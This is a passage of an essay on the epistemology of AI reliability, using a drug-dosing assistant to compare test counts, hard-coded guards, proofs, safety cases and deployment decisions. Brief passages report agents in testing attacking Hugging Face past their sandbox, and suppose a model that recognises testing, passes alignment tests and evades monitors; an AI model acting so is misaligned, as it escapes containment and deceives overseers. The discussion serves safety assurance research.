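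When a question has only these two answers, the model requires only that the answer be true and have a probability of at least t. It then gives the same limits as simple reliabilism. If the question is "Will this ticket win?", it also allows a ticket holder to know that she will lose. Goodman and Salow recognize that this may make knowledge too easy, and suggest that we might deny that any conversation supplies such a question. But the limit of 10,050 doesn't depend on having a two-answer question. If the question is "Which of these N queries, if any, will fail?", the most probable answer is still "none", and the other answers together have the same probability as before.

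The result changes if one query *must* fail. Suppose an auditor has secretly arranged for the assistant to fail on exactly one of a million queries, chosen at random, and the question is which one. Each answer has a probability of one in a million, so all the answers are equally normal, with a typicality of 1. Since 1 − 1/1 is 0, nobody can rule out any of them. No user can know that her query will succeed, although each query has a 99.9999 percent chance of success. Parity reasoning about lottery tickets gives the same result.

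The real assistant isn't guaranteed to fail, but over a million queries the verdict on each one is the same. The chance of no failures is about 37 percent, so possibilities with exactly one failure have a typicality of 63 percent, and the tester can't rule them out. So if the question is which queries will fail, if any, she doesn't know of any particular query that it won't fail. She can rule out five or more failures because they have a typicality of about 0.4 percent. If none occurs, she could have known that there would be at most four, which is closer to knowing a rate claim than to knowing that no failure will occur.

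Small differences between queries can have implausibly large effects in this model. Goodman and Salow give the example of a lottery in which Alice holds 999 tickets and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If Alice is going to lose, someone could know that she will, but couldn't know the same about any other loser. To avoid this, they are inclined to add a requirement that any answer a person rules out be much less probable than the true answer. If t is 0.99, it must be at least 100 times less probable. For the yes-or-no question about the assistant, this lowers the limit only slightly, from 10,050 queries to 9,950.

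The choice of prior matters much more, because these are probabilities given the tester's evidence. A tester with a uniform prior and 3 million clean tests could know that about the next 30,000 queries will go well. The earlier tester, who began with a 10 percent probability that the assistant cannot fail, could know that a whole day will pass without a failure, if it does. Whether the clean record gives such knowledge therefore depends on which prior is reasonable, which the model doesn't determine.

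### Whether knowledge depends on the question

The tester can know that the clinician's query won't fail if the question is whether that query will fail, but with the same evidence she can't know this if the question is which of a million queries, including the clinician's, will fail. Goodman and Salow explain this by saying that the word "know" depends on context, because the question under discussion varies between conversations.

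They use this dependence to deal with the accumulation of small risks. Relative to any one question, a person knows whatever follows from what she knows, and everything she knows has a joint probability of at least t. But she may know different things relative to different questions, and there may be no single question relative to which she knows them all. Ten million users could each truly say "I know that my answer will be good" without anyone knowing that all ten million answers will be good. This approach preserves multi-premise closure within each conversation and avoids Williamson's conclusion that people can know very improbable things.

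Someone who asks a narrower question can know more about one subject and less about another. In one of Goodman and Salow's examples, ten people each flip a coin until it lands heads. With t at 0.95, a person who asks how many tails there will be in total should believe there will be between 2 and 18, and that each person will finish within 19 flips. If she asks instead how many flips it will take for everyone to finish, she should believe it will take between 2 and 8, but for all she believes, there could be as many as 70 tails in total.

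Another argument for dependence on the question doesn't involve large numbers. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow imagine that Bjorn weighs himself on a badly inaccurate scale and takes his temperature with an accurate thermometer. If a single ranking of normality covers both instruments, a situation in which only the thermometer is badly wrong may be just as normal as the actual one. Bjorn then can't rule it out, so the error in his scale prevents him from knowing his temperature. In the same way, one dangerous answer anywhere in a deployment could prevent every other user from knowing that her own answer was good, unless each user's query raises a separate question.

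The alternative is to rank situations along many dimensions, one for each instrument or query, and count one situation as more normal than another only if it is at least as normal on every dimension. Bjorn could then know his temperature, and each user could know about her own answer, without any change of question. But with enough dimensions, a person could know that nothing will go wrong on any of them even though something almost certainly will. Goodman and Salow don't decide between the two approaches. They think the choice depends on whether anyone can give a suitably constrained account of how context supplies the question.

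A developer could exploit the lack of such an account. Suppose her system has a failure rate of one in a million and receives a billion queries a day. She could divide a day's queries into 100,000 batches of 10,000 and, considering each batch separately, claim to know that no query in it will fail. About 99,000 of these claims would be true, although she could be practically certain that hundreds of queries would fail that day. Each claim might be acceptable alone, but together they would give a reader a very misleading impression.

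Smith raises a different objection in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*. If the question is how many of 100 fair coin flips will land heads, then with t at 0.9 a woman can justifiably believe that the number will be between 42 and 58. Now suppose the flips decide a lottery in which each possible sequence belongs to one ticket. Her ticket's sequence has 59 heads and her friend's has 58. If she justifiably believes that her own ticket will lose but not that his will, it seems that she should try to swap, and perhaps even pay him to do so, although both tickets have the same chance of winning.

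Making justification relative to a question doesn't solve this problem, because swapping can't be rational relative to one question and irrational relative to another. Smith adds that irrelevant discoveries could change what a person may truly say she is justified in believing. Suppose she finds a yellow dot on one side of each coin, half of them on heads and half on tails, and starts to ask how many dots will show as well as how many heads. On Goodman and Salow's model, the range of heads she can say she is justified in expecting widens from 42–58 to 40–60, although the dots don't affect how the coins land. The model needs a rule for choosing the question, much as reliabilism needs a rule for choosing the process type to solve the generality problem.

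### Failures that would need a special explanation

Smith thinks that how abnormal a possibility is depends on how much explanation it would need, not on its probability. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, he uses this idea to define *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if the most normal possibilities in which the evidence is true and the claim is false are less normal than the most normal ones in which both are true.

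Smith's main example is a computer that picks its background colour at random when it starts. Of a million possible values, 999,999 give blue and one gives red. Smith turns it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random process, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce is more likely to be wrong than Smith, since he could be hallucinating or there could be a coloured light on the screen. But an error by Bruce would need an explanation, while an error by Smith would not, because the red value requires no more explanation than any of the blue ones. Smith concludes that Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue, while Smith is justified in believing only that it is very probably blue.

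An outcome can be normal in this sense without being frequent. A man might normally get home by six even though roadworks delay him every day, because the roadworks explain why he is late. The idea also applies beyond machines. In *Between Probability and Certainty*, Smith describes a concert where 99 of the 100 people present got in without paying. It is 99 percent likely that Joe, one of the 100, didn't pay, but most people wouldn't punish him on that evidence alone. They might if a witness testified to seeing him climb the fence, even if witnesses are wrong more than 1 percent of the time. If the testimony were false, the witness must have lied or misperceived, whereas Joe could be the one person who paid without anything abnormal having happened.

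This is a theory of justification, but Smith holds that justification is what makes a belief a good candidate for knowledge. If he is right, a tester whose evidence doesn't normically support the belief that a system will not fail doesn't know this, even if her belief turns out to be true. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) criticize Smith's view in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, but they say it explains well why lottery beliefs differ from ordinary beliefs based on perception or testimony.

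### An unlucky sample and a hard-coded block

A tester who relies on the assistant's failure rate is in the same position as Smith outside the room. When the software makes the one draw in 1,100 that gives "2500", nothing has malfunctioned, and the result needs no more explanation than any other. The failure rate therefore doesn't normically support the belief that the next answer will be right. Lowering the temperature would make the bad draw rarer, but the draw still wouldn't need any more explanation.

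Suppose the developers add a hard-coded block that looks up each dose in a drug database and withholds any answer above the listed maximum. If "2500" still reached the clinician, the error would need an explanation, such as a bug, a wrong entry in the database, or an engineer having switched the block off. An engineer who has read the code and checked the entry therefore has normic support for believing that the assistant won't give this overdose, even if her evidence leaves a one in 1,000 chance of a bug. On Smith's view, she could be justified in her belief while a tester whose evidence leaves a one in a million chance of error is not.

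The kind of evidence she has matters more than the existence of the block. If she knew only that blocks of this sort let through one bad answer in 1,000, she would be relying on a statistic again. This explains why Annie, in Ochoa's intergalactic lottery, doesn't know that she has lost. Her winning would have taken enormous changes, but given her evidence, a win would not have needed explaining. Because the kind of evidence matters, developers also have a reason to seek evidence from design and verification.

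Other failures are harder to classify. If the model gives "2500" because it learned from a page with a misplaced decimal point, the mistake has an explanation. But a tester may know that the model has learned some errors of this kind, and that the queries it receives are more or less random. A query that happens to trigger one of those errors then needs no special explanation. A test record that shows only how rarely this happens doesn't give her normic support either.

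### The costs of Smith's view

Smith calls his position on coin flips "austere". He holds that before someone flips 100 fair coins, nobody is justified in believing that they won't all land heads, because that sequence needs no more explanation than any other. For the same reason, the programmer isn't justified in believing that her agent won't fail 999 times in a row. Smith can therefore answer Dorr and colleagues' puzzle by rejecting its first claim, but he then has to show that the same scepticism doesn't extend to other beliefs.

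If nobody can justifiably rule out 100 coins all landing heads, the same doubt most obviously extends to measuring instruments. Many tiny random disturbances affect a digital scale, and in principle they could add up to a large error, much as the coins could all land heads. It is then hard to see how a scale could justify any belief about an object's weight. Smith replies that a scale, unlike a set of coins, has a function. If its reading is far from the true weight, the scale isn't working properly, whatever the cause, so a large error is less normal than a small one.

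The assistant also has a function, so this reply complicates the verdict on it. Giving the wrong dose seems to be a malfunction even when the cause is an unlucky draw, so a clinician who has never heard of random sampling might be justified in expecting the right dose. But Smith adds that specific information about a random process can remove this kind of justification. Knowing that one outcome would cause a large error can be enough, even for someone who doesn't know which outcome it is. The tester, who knows how sampling works, would then have less justification than the clinician. Zhao's condition about being aware of a close error had a similar consequence.

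Smith imagines a cat in a box that will fill with lethal gas if 100 coins land in one particular sequence, which has a chance of about one in 10^30. Despite those odds, on his view, a person who knows about the arrangement isn't justified in believing that the cat is alive. He argues that his opponents face a similar result if they think people can rule out only striking sequences, such as 100 heads, because the lethal sequence might be an ordinary one. Even so, the result is hard to accept. It implies that an informed developer isn't justified in believing that a bad draw won't happen while any chance of one remains.

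Testers face a more serious difficulty with the rate claim. Suppose you take a coin from a bag that holds one fair coin and one double-headed coin, and it lands heads 100 times in a row. On Goodman and Salow's model, you can come to know that it is double-headed. On Smith's view, you aren't even justified in believing it, because a fair coin could have produced the same run, and that would need no special explanation. Goodman and Salow think people learn laws of nature in a similar way. Smith disagrees, but leaves his reasons for another occasion.

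The coin is a good model of the assistant's test record, whatever is true of laws of nature. A system that fails more than once in a million queries could pass 3 million tests by luck. If that luck needs no explanation and justification requires normic support, the tester isn't justified in believing outright that the failure rate is below one in a million, only that it very probably is. Testing seems best able to establish claims about failure rates, so this is a strong reason to doubt that justification always requires normic support. It is a weaker objection to the claim that statistics alone don't give knowledge about a particular query, since someone could accept that claim and still allow people to learn failure rates by testing.

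Smith's view also has trouble with the accumulation of risk. Because Smith denies that lottery odds justify belief, he can keep the principle that people can justifiably believe what follows from their justified beliefs. He accepts that, as a result, a justified belief may be very improbable. Suppose a developer has read the code for 1,000 hard-coded blocks, and her evidence leaves each with an independent 1 in 200 chance of a hidden bug. The chance that at least one has a bug is more than 99 percent. Yet on Smith's view, if her evidence normically supports the claim that each block is sound, she is justified in believing that all of them are. Goodman and Salow's model doesn't allow this, because it requires anything a person knows or justifiably believes to have a probability of at least t.

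## Safety cases and evidence about how a system works

An engineer who has read the code for a hard-coded dose block has evidence she could not get from any number of passed tests. But the block is only one part of the assistant. To reach a conclusion about the whole system, developers must combine her review with the test results, the accuracy of the drug database, and what they know about the users. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case.

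### The top claim

Every safety case argues for a main conclusion, called the *top claim*, which is usually that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this to mean that the system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model with highly dangerous capabilities only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

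Like a rate claim, a top claim of this kind can be true even if the system sometimes fails, so a favourable review of a safety case doesn't rule out failures. For example, Edge Case, an engineering firm, spent three months reviewing the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, the reviewers examined the argument's structure and a sample of the evidence, and found the case well structured, up to date and in line with good practice. (Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the companies say he had no influence on the findings.) Someone could accept these findings and still expect one of the trucks to crash eventually.

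### An example about cyberattacks

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues work through part of a safety case about people using an AI system for cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They support it with an *inability argument*, which aims to show that the system can't cause the harm. Developers of a more capable system would have to argue instead that their controls would prevent the harm, or that they can trust the system not to cause it.

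The top claim rests on two sub-claims. The first is that the system wouldn't make conventional attackers more dangerous in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

"No risk" sounds stronger than the top claim, but the argument for it supports something weaker. Barrett and colleagues' supporting claims, with details invented for illustration, include that the developers would need at most 7 days to detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline, and that no such attack would do more than $1 billion of harm in that time. Both could be true even if an attack did $900 million of harm. Anyone who wants to know whether a safety case supports the belief that a system will not fail therefore has to read the evidence beneath its claims.

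Each step also needs assumptions, which Barrett and colleagues write out as *side-claims*. The 7-day limit depends on how long the developers would take to notice the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down. These times add up to the limit only if the developers start each task as soon as they finish the one before. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill, and the side-claim is that the drill resembled a real emergency. The evidence for the $1 billion limit is that no new kind of attack has so far done more harm than that in the week after someone detected it. Attacks that use AI could easily be worse, so this step has the same weakness as testing the assistant on one mix of queries and deploying it on another.

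A reason to doubt any part of the argument is a *defeater*. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which we can illustrate with the shutdown drill:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a real shutdown that took a month.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that someone recorded the drill's timings wrongly.
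- An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. The timings may be accurate, but the staff may have known about the drill in advance.

### Soundness and confidence

Barrett and colleagues assess this argument with Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for critical systems. A system's developers first build a logically sound argument for the top claim, then look for defeaters and try to answer them, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. They can also estimate how probable the top claim is, but only after judging the argument sound.

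An argument is sound in this sense if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step passes a threshold of probability or credibility that the developers set beforehand. Once the evidence for a claim passes that threshold, the developers treat the claim as true and reason from it. Barrett and colleagues recommend just two rules for the deductive steps, combining claims and *modus ponens*, because people rarely misapply them.

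Together, these produce Kyburg's paradox. In a safety case, they can lead to a "sound" argument for a top claim that is probably false, which is a good reason to assess probability separately.

The part of the safety case that Barrett and colleagues analysed had 7 components, and 95 percent confidence in its conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each of them. If the components are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.993^7, or about 95.2 percent. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, since 7 × 0.7 percent is 4.9 percent, and the total doubt can't exceed this sum even if the components aren't independent. A full safety case is much larger. With 100 components at 99.3 percent each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 50 percent if the components are independent, and could be as low as 30 percent if they aren't. To guarantee 95 percent, the developers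 would need 99.95 percent confidence in every component.

These figures apply to an argument that fails if any one component fails. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. For example, if two independent arguments each leave 10 percent doubt, together they leave 1 percent.

It is harder to say where a figure like 99.3 percent would come from. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, with language models playing the experts. Other people can reproduce these estimates, which is an advantage over asking a few employees. But the estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training might all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues conclude that making the estimates can improve a safety case, but they leave open whether any practical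 method can give the very high confidence that catastrophic risks require. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such numbers negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the numbers only to compare arguments or to decide where more work is needed.

Barrett and colleagues also separate confidence in an argument from any probability in the claim itself. They compare a developer to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95 percent describes the forecaster's record and isn't part of the forecast. A developer can claim that her system poses no cyber risk, or make the weaker claim that it has at most some small chance of causing harm above a stated amount. She can usually be more confident of the weaker claim. A tester can likewise choose between believing that a system will not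 fail and making a claim about its failure rate.

### Understanding the system and its hazards

For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby think confidence should come mainly from "near-complete understanding". Engineers should understand how the system works, what its hazards are, how they have removed or reduced each hazard, and how they can be sure they did so correctly. The required failure rates are so low that testing alone can't show a system meets them.

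After engineers have decided what the system must do to be safe, they must verify that the design meets those requirements, that the finished system matches the design, and that anything else in the system is harmless. The last check is necessary because a system can contain code that its design doesn't call for, such as when a programmer installs a whole library to get one function.

Most of the danger may lie in a system's safety requirements, because a system can meet them exactly and still cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Engineers have traced all the system failures behind such accidents to the requirements, which may have rested on a poor hazard analysis or a wrong picture of the environment. Before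 the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers of an automatic flight-control function had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Developers of general-purpose AI can't verify a trained model as they would ordinary software. They also can't list all the hazards, because they don't know everything people will use it for. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the available methods, such as random testing and *red-teaming* (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses), "deliver very low confidence".

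They recommend surrounding the model with *guards*, such as the dose block. These are simpler components that check what the model does and that engineers can understand fully. Guards work well when checking a result is easier than producing it. Looking up a drug's maximum dose is much easier than working out the right dose for a particular patient, but the block doesn't check whether 250 milligrams is right for this patient. Other guards may need AI themselves, such as one that must recognise a pedestrian before stopping a car.

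### Indefeasible justification and knowledge

Bloomfield and Rushby also say the finished argument should be *indefeasible*, which means that the assessors "cannot conceive of any new information that would change our judgments". The assessors must refute every defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk, but a doubt counts only if it is credible and could change the decision.

The term comes from epistemology. In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson responded to Gettier's cases by proposing that knowledge is justified true belief that no further truth would undermine. The woman who reads the stopped clock lacks knowledge on this view, because her justification would disappear if she learned that the clock had stopped at midnight.

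The engineering standard depends on what the assessors can conceive of, while Lehrer and Paxson's depends on what is true. A team that never thinks about a faulty sensor could honestly call its argument indefeasible even though there is a fact that would undermine it. The top claim could even be false, and therefore not known. In another respect, the engineering standard is stricter than ordinary knowledge, since people know who the President is even though they can easily imagine a news report that would change their minds.

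A tester who relies on a count can't meet the engineering standard for believing that the system will not fail. She can easily imagine information that would change her mind about the next query, such as a report that similar queries have just failed. A claim about the failure rate is more robust, because a single failure would weaken it only a little. Claims that the risk is acceptable are similarly robust, so they fit the standard better.

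The philosophical version has a different problem. Suppose the clinician's query will go well today, but someone else's, query 907, will fail. Then it is true that *either the clinician's query or query 907 will fail*. If the tester learned only this, she would have to give each of the two about an even chance of failing, and would no longer be justified in expecting the clinician's to go well. So on the simplest version of the theory, one failure anywhere would prevent her from knowing that any other query will succeed. The same argument works against almost any belief that involves a little doubt, so defenders of the theory have to explain why truths like this one are merely misleading.

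### Counting successes, blocking the failure and proving that it can't happen

Developers could offer three kinds of evidence that nobody will see a dose above the drug's listed maximum in a day of a billion queries. They could cite 3 million tests in which the assistant never gave such a dose, install the dose block and have an engineer review it, or prove mathematically that the block's code never passes an answer containing such a dose.

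A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, including inputs nobody has thought to test. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of argument stronger in principle than statistical testing, provided engineers have dealt with doubts about the assumptions. They compare two arguments that a nuclear power station can't explode like a bomb. The argument that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that a core with enough material is very unlikely to melt into the wrong shape.

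But all three kinds of evidence depend on assumptions:

| | Count of clean tests | Reviewed block | Proof about the block's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The people checking the answers recognised every overdose | The block applies the right rule | The formal rule means what the engineers intended |
| Environment | Real users send the same mix of queries as the testers | The database is correct, and the block recognises doses however the assistant writes them | The same, unless the proof also covers how the block reads doses |
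| Installation | The deployed model is the one they tested | The block is switched on, and every answer passes through it | The same, and the running program matches the code in the proof |

If the listed maximum is for adults, the block would allow a dose that is dangerous for a baby, even though the proof is correct. The block could also miss a dose that the assistant writes as "two and a half grams" if it detects only digits. A tester reading the assistant's answers could notice either problem, so testing can expose a false assumption behind a proof.

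False assumptions can also make good test results unreliable as evidence. A record of test runs that caused no outside harm supports a prediction about the next run only if the sandbox (the isolated computer environment for the tests) contains the system. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone is not enough, after agents it was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

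The three kinds of evidence also differ in how doubt grows with the number of queries. Suppose an engineer has the proof and is 99 percent confident that all its assumptions will hold throughout the day. If they hold, none of the day's billion answers will contain an overdose, so she can be at least 99 percent confident of a clean day. A tester with a uniform prior and 3 million clean tests should give a clean day a probability of only 0.3 percent. For the next query alone, the tester can be 99.99997 percent confident, while the proof by itself gives the engineer a lower bound of only 99 percent. The tester's confidence is so much lower for the whole day because each query adds a further chance of failure, whereas the engineer's 1 percent doubt about her assumptions already covers every query.

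Using both helps most with the next query. Suppose the tests were run on the model without the block, and its overdose rate really is at most one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the block doesn't work, independent of what the model does, the chance of an overdose on the next query is at most one in 100 million. The chance of at least one overdose during the whole day can still be as high as 1 percent, and if the block does fail, about a thousand people could see an overdose.

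Assurance 2.0 includes a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in supporting a claim C:

P(C | E₂ and E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and C. On a uniform prior, one more clean test is almost certain after 3 million clean tests, so it can raise the probability of any claim by at most about one part in 3 million. Another 3 million clean tests would have only about a 50 percent chance, so they could double the probability of a clean day, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. A code review can do much more. If the engineer is 90 percent confident that the block works, and a review would pass every working block but only a tenth of faulty ones, a successful review raises her confidence to about 98.9 percent.

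A block or a proof can also give the engineer normic support, since a failure would then need a special explanation. With either one, she can reach a conclusion about the whole day directly, without combining a billion beliefs about single queries. Risk can still accumulate across her assumptions, but there may be only a few of them. If they are true, and she has good evidence that they couldn't easily have been false, she has a much better claim than the tester to know that this failure won't happen that day. That doesn't mean she knows that no other kind of failure will happen.

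### Independent checks

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that alignment researchers must justify, "to very high confidence", the claim that no unacceptable failure will occur. Navaie calls this an "evidence-of-absence problem", made harder because an advanced model might hide its bad behaviour during tests. But the paper also accepts that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is comprehensively safe, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited. It therefore proposes eight principles for documenting and checking safety research, and states explicitly that following them would not certify any system as safe.

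One of the principles is that someone independent should verify important claims. To see how often this happens, Navaie examined ten alignment papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal workings of models, and one on robustness. Nine contained a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

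Navaie was the only person who coded the papers, and a planned study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is still in progress. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 percent. (The method used earlier for the assistant's clean tests gives a similar upper bound of about 26 percent.) Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common, but the interval includes rates above one paper in four. A paper also can't cite a replication done after it was published. Still, a developer who relies on this kind of research in a safety case should expect reviewers to ask who else has checked it.

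### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning* run, which trains one of the most advanced models by rewarding it for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

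The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on training tasks and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and have a system that can automatically pause a run when a model does something dangerous. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment. A safety case based on them would therefore show at most that the risk of continuing a training run is acceptable, not that the finished model will never fail a user.

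The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists further items in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, including written dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the remaining risk. He thinks the list would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that completing it all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. To turn the list into an argument, developers also have to show that the precautions are enough.

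By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. At each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient, reasoning that if one layer fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. This reasoning needs a side-claim that the layers won't all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that could tell when developers were watching might both pass the alignment tests and avoid alerting the monitors.

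## What a decision to deploy needs

Even when a safety case shows that the risk is acceptable, someone has to decide whether to release the system and with which safeguards. Some philosophers think that people should act only on what they know. If they are right, it matters whether developers rely on the belief that the assistant will not fail or on the claim that it fails on fewer than one query in a million.

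### Acting on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley start *Knowledge and Action* (2008) from the way people criticize each other's decisions. If Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend down the wrong street, the friend can complain that Hannah didn't *know* it was there. They also describe someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize. When somebody offers him a cent for it, he reasons that the ticket will lose, so he will get nothing by keeping it and should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd even if the ticket will lose, and Hawthorne and Stanley think the most natural explanation is that he doesn't know that it will.

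They propose a *knowledge norm of action*. A choice depends on a claim if the best option differs depending on whether the claim is true. For such choices, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it.

Whether to install the dose block depends in this way on whether the assistant will give an overdose, since the block wastes money if it won't. Under this norm, a developer must know that no overdose will occur before she may use that as her reason to skip the block. On several of the accounts discussed earlier, she could know this about one user over a year, but could hardly know it about the whole deployment over a day.

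A developer can still act on the risk. Hawthorne and Stanley accept that people often act on known probabilities, as when someone takes an umbrella because she knows that rain is fairly likely. If she knew that it *would* rain, she might cancel her walk. Similarly, a developer who knows the claim about the assistant's failure rate can use it as her reason. If she isn't sure that she knows it, she can rely on the fact that the assistant passed 3 million tests, which she does know.

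The norm applies to a person's reasons as well as her actions. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a doctor who performs a dangerous operation that is worth the risk, but who reasons simply that the patient will not die. The doctor is right to operate, but the reason is bad. Similarly, a developer could be right to release a system but do so for the bad reason that it will never fail. The same reasoning would have led her to release it even if failures had been 100 times more common.

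The wording of a rule can also change what people need to know. Suppose a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. The assistant would be wrong to take it out without knowing whether it is done, even if it is. Similarly, if a regulator orders developers to release a system only if it will not give an overdose, they need to know that no overdose will occur, which testing can't show for a large deployment. If the order instead allowed one overdose per million queries, they would only need to know that the rate is no higher than that.

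### Saying what one knows

Williamson defends a similar norm for assertion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". The norm would explain why people don't say "The ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will", even though that sentence could easily be true.

Suppose a company announces that its assistant will not give anyone an overdose that day. If the assistant gives one later that day, the company has broken Williamson's norm, however good its tests were. Announcing only the rate claim would be less risky, since one overdose wouldn't make it false. But the company would also need to know that the rate claim is true, and a clean record at 95 percent confidence may not be enough for it to know this. The company could safely say that no overdose occurred in 3 million tests.

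In *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, Hill and Schechter doubt that assertion requires knowledge. They point out that people don't usually criticize a speaker who had good reasons for what she said but turned out to be wrong. Williamson says she broke the knowledge norm but has an excuse. Hill and Schechter reply that a norm of justified belief would be simpler, because fewer speakers would need excuses.

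They offer another explanation for people's reluctance to say that a lottery ticket will lose. Someone who asserts something suggests that, of all the things she has good reason to believe, it is the most useful to her listener. If Mary is deciding whether to sell her ticket for a cent, a friend shouldn't just tell her that it will lose, because she needs to consider her small chance of winning. But if Dan is working out whether he can afford a sailboat, a friend can properly tell him, "We both know that you're not going to win the lottery."

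On this view, a company could know that its assistant won't give an overdose in a hospital this year and still mislead the hospital by saying so. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a check on every answer needs to know the failure rate.

### Acting on degrees of belief

Hill and Schechter also reject the knowledge norm of action. In their example, Jill is in Providence and sees a man who looks exactly like Jack. She waves, and he smiles as if he recognizes her, so she thinks she knows that Jack isn't in New York. She still wouldn't bet her children's lives on it, and nobody would blame her. Knowing something is therefore not always enough to justify acting on it. Knowledge isn't always necessary either. If Jane plans a day at the beach because a reliable forecast predicted sunshine, she has reasoned well even if it rains. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also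 argues that people may treat something as a reason without knowing it.

Hill and Schechter think that good decisions depend on how confident a person should be in each possible outcome. As a simplification, they assume that people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Calculating this takes effort, so it makes sense to treat very small probabilities as zero when that wouldn't change the decision. Dan can ignore his chance of winning the lottery when he plans his budget, but Mary has to consider hers when somebody offers her a cent for her ticket. If it is one of 10 million tickets and the prize is $5 million, it is worth 50 cents on average, which is 50 times the offer.

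People can often tell in advance when this shortcut is harmless. It is usually safe if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and no outcome is very good or very bad. Hill and Schechter add that it may fail when there are very many unlikely outcomes, as there are in a large deployment.

### One choice worked both ways

Suppose a firm expects to send the assistant 100,000 queries in a year, and each answer saves $3 of staff time. One query in a million leads to a serious failure, which costs $5 million, including the harm to the person injured. (Putting a price on an injury is crude, but any decision about how much to spend preventing one implies some price.) The firm can pay $1 per query for a check that catches nine in ten failures.

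| Option | Value if the firm takes it as known that no failure will occur | Expected value at one failure in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use the assistant | $0 | $0 |
| Use it without the check | $300,000 | −$200,000 |
| Use it with the check | $200,000 | $150,000 |

On average, 100,000 queries lead to 0.1 failures, so using the assistant without the check has an expected harm of $500,000, which makes it worse than not using the assistant at all. With the check, the expected harm falls to $50,000. If the firm treats "no failure will occur" as known, however, the check looks like a waste of $100,000.

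A firm that skips the check has about a 90 percent chance of a year without failures. If no failure occurs, the firm ends up $100,000 better off, and its belief that none would occur was true and well supported. Skipping the check was still a mistake, because the firm took about a 10 percent chance of a failure that would cost 50 times as much as the check.

Skipping the check is a mistake even for a single query. It saves $1 but adds $4.50 of expected harm, although the query is 99.9999 percent likely to go well. Whether failures cluster also makes no difference, because the expected harm depends only on the average number of failures.

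Skipping the check is better only if the failure rate is below about one in 4.5 million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low with 95 percent confidence would take about 13.5 million tests without a failure, but the developers ran 3 million.

A firm that follows Hill and Schechter doesn't need to know any such limit. Expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, so the firm can use the average rate given its evidence. With a uniform prior, 3 million clean tests give an average of about one in 3 million. The firm should then expect to gain about $133,000 without the check and $183,000 with it. Using the assistant without the check no longer looks like a loss, but buying the check is still best.

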